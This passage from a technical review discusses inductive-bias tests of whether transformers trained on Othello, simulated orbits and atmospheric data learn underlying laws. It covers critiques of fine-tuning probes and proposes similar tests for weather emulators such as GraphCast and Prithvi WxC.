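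Networks trained on Othello showed a similar contrast. One trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board. Random play visits states that good players avoid. The weather record is more like the championship games, because it contains only what the atmosphere did. The closest equivalent in this field to training on random games is the set of simulations with randomly varied CO₂, which taught an emulator to separate the effect of CO₂ from that of the sea.

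### The inductive-bias test

Kepler described planetary orbits accurately as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer with 109 million parameters would learn such a law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

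Their test relies on a network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to learn when many rules fit the few examples given.

1. Choose the state that the network should have learned. For a planet and its star, this is six numbers: two masses, a relative position and a relative velocity.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of the six numbers, and compute it for 100 examples. Repeat with new weights to make 100 small datasets.
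3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Two inputs with nearly the same state should receive nearly the same prediction from each copy, and inputs with different states should usually receive different ones. An "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, shows how close the predictions ought to be.

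When there are only finitely many states, as in Othello, each board receives a random label of 0 or 1, and the last step gives two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A network that always gave the same answer would do well on the first score and fail the second.

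The orbit network did badly, as its copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's m₁m₂/r². One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of an oracle that copied the answers of the two most similar known states. Because such a search will fit some formula to any set of poor predictions, the formulas show that the network's forces were wrong, but not necessarily that it encodes five different laws.

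The Othello results raise a doubt about the test. After training on games, the transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both learned to tell which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time and the copy 75%. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board from the games that the scores did not reflect. Across types of network, though, Vafa and colleagues found that better scores tend to go with better learning of such tasks. They also found that the networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, which their training never required them to tell apart.

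### Objections to the orbit result

Two studies from February 2026 dispute what the orbit network's failure means. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this too roughly (R² of 0.86) for a force that depends on distance.

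Liu and colleagues trained smaller networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs to limit the build-up of errors. With a history of 100 positions, a simple readout of a network's activations gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network that fitted ellipses also forecast better at long range, because a long history averages out noise. This resembles the finding that emulators trained on coarser data forecast better but lose the butterfly effect. However, every orbit had the same central mass, so the force depended only on position, whereas the networks in the original study also had to handle stars of different masses.

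GraphCast takes only two atmospheric states as input, so it can't forecast by fitting a curve to a long history. It could still forecast well without learning the dynamics, by learning typical sequences from 40 years of examples.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to fine-tuning itself as a test because it changes the network under study. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. A linear readout from the frozen network recovered the inverse-square law, with a correlation above 0.90 on unfamiliar systems, whereas methods that adapted the network could reduce it to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned physics that it hasn't. When the network had failed to learn a simulated supernova, full fine-tuning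 still let it predict the energy with an average error of 18%, apparently by teaching it the answer.

Their fluid results are weaker support for frozen readouts. In a simulated turbulent layer, the readout gave an internal energy of 1.48 times the pressure, against a true value of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so this result has the same weakness as the probes that found temperature in Aurora. A frozen readout shows that information is present, whereas Vafa and colleagues designed their test to check whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new.

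### Learned simulators and video models

In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions so that the agent can plan. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three such systems on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The study ran each network's internal state forward under a recorded series of actions and compared it with the state the network computed from the real observations. Agents often earned high rewards even though the two states soon diverged. One system also had parts trained to predict reward and choose actions. When these were removed and planning used the dynamics alone, performance collapsed on two of the three tasks for the versions that learned from images.

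Versions that received the true positions and velocities did much better, since velocity is hard to infer from images. Emulators have this advantage because wind is one of their inputs. Most also convert their internal state back to a weather map at every step, so researchers can already check the dynamics in physical units from an ordinary forecast.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and 0.81, while probes of the raw image failed. Probes for the paddle's position reached 0.999 or more, but so did a probe of the image. Zhang also shifted the activations along the ball-position direction. Larger shifts changed the prediction more, but a shift in almost any direction might do the same. The Othello edits were more convincing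 because the new moves were the legal ones for the altered board.

*RolloutFaith* (2026) notes that evaluations of world models do not make a single internal change and track its effect on the network's later predictions. The researchers in the GraphCast experiments did not do this either; they reapplied their edits at every step. Editing the network only at the first step would show whether its learned dynamics sustain a stronger storm or whether the storm depends on repeated edits.

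The closest parallel to the planted weather disturbances comes from video. In November, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six video generators to predict how an object hanging from a ceiling swings in an earthquake, without a physics term in the training objective. In each of three tests, at least five of the six reproduced the response. The hardest test depended on an effect about a hundred times fainter in the training signal than the easiest did. In further experiments, the models learned sustained motion better than brief impacts.

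### Weather as a test bed

As a test case, weather combines advantages that board games and orbits have only separately. Meteorologists know the equations, as physicists do for orbits, but the atmosphere is far too complex for a network to memorise. Independent simulators can compute the correct outcome of experiments that never happened in nature. Every output has physical units, so researchers can check winds against pressure without training a probe. A century of theory also provides experiments with known results, such as adding a heat source at the equator or a pressure dip with no wind around it.

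The ground truth is less clear for weather than for Othello or simulated orbits. An Othello position is either legal or not, but ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis agree on only about half of ERA5's heat records for 2022. ERA5 also contains approximations from the IFS, the forecast model used to produce it, whereas the rules being tested in Othello and the orbit simulations are exactly the ones that generated the data.

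A third difference is that the Othello network had to construct the board from a list of moves, and the orbit network had to infer velocities and masses, whereas an emulator receives temperature, wind, humidity and height for the whole globe. Finding these four variables inside an emulator therefore proves almost nothing. The emulator must learn how they change, and disturbance experiments test this more directly than probes do. Probes are more informative for quantities the emulator does not receive, such as soil moisture and sea ice.

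### An inductive-bias test for an emulator

No one appears to have run the full test on a weather emulator. The emulator's input is already most of the state, so a better target would be a quantity that it neither receives nor forecasts but that follows from its inputs by a known law, as force follows from mass and distance. For Pangu-Weather, vertical motion would work, because conservation of mass determines it from the horizontal winds. Researchers could invent 100 quantities that depend only on vertical motion, fine-tune a separate copy of the network on a few examples of each, and check whether each copy makes similar predictions for places with similar vertical motion.

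A sharper test would fine-tune an emulator to output the Coriolis force using only examples from the northern hemisphere, then apply it in the southern hemisphere, where the force reverses. Both experiments need a control with the same architecture and random weights. They also need a readout from the frozen network, in case fine-tuning does the damage that Internò and colleagues describe.

Two existing studies partly address this question. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on data with capped rain in storms outside the Dubai area, its rain forecast for Dubai fell too. In effect, they taught the network a new rule, and it grouped storms by type more than by place when applying it. But they tested only one rule, in one network, on one storm.

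Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations*, gave an emulator a new physical quantity to predict. They used Prithvi WxC and chose the momentum that gravity waves carry upwards. These are ripples that form when air flows over mountains or rises in storms, and the flux is

F = u′ω′/g

where u′ and ω′ are the waves' horizontal and vertical motion. The network received the atmosphere on a grid of about 280 km, too coarse to show most of the waves, so it had to infer them from the larger flow. This is closer to the Othello problem than most weather tests are. Gupta and colleagues kept Prithvi's main layers frozen, added new layers before and after them, and trained these on 47 months of data from ERA5.

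Prithvi's version was compared with a smaller network trained from scratch. In the held-out month, its flux over the Southern Ocean had a correlation of 0.97 with ERA5's, against 0.76 for the smaller network. It also did better in the upper stratosphere, which Prithvi's original training had not covered. That training used MERRA-2, so the gain cannot come from earlier exposure to ERA5.

The study is still far from an inductive-bias test. About 35,000 hourly maps are enough for the added layers to learn much of the answer, and Gupta and colleagues did not check whether the predictions follow a physical law under new conditions. They also point out that the IFS generated all the gravity waves in ERA5, so the target is itself model output. The two networks differed in size and design as well as in training, so the source of the gain is uncertain. Repeating the experiment with random weights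 in Prithvi's frozen layers, and with 100 maps instead of 35,000, would show how much Prithvi's earlier training on weather contributed.
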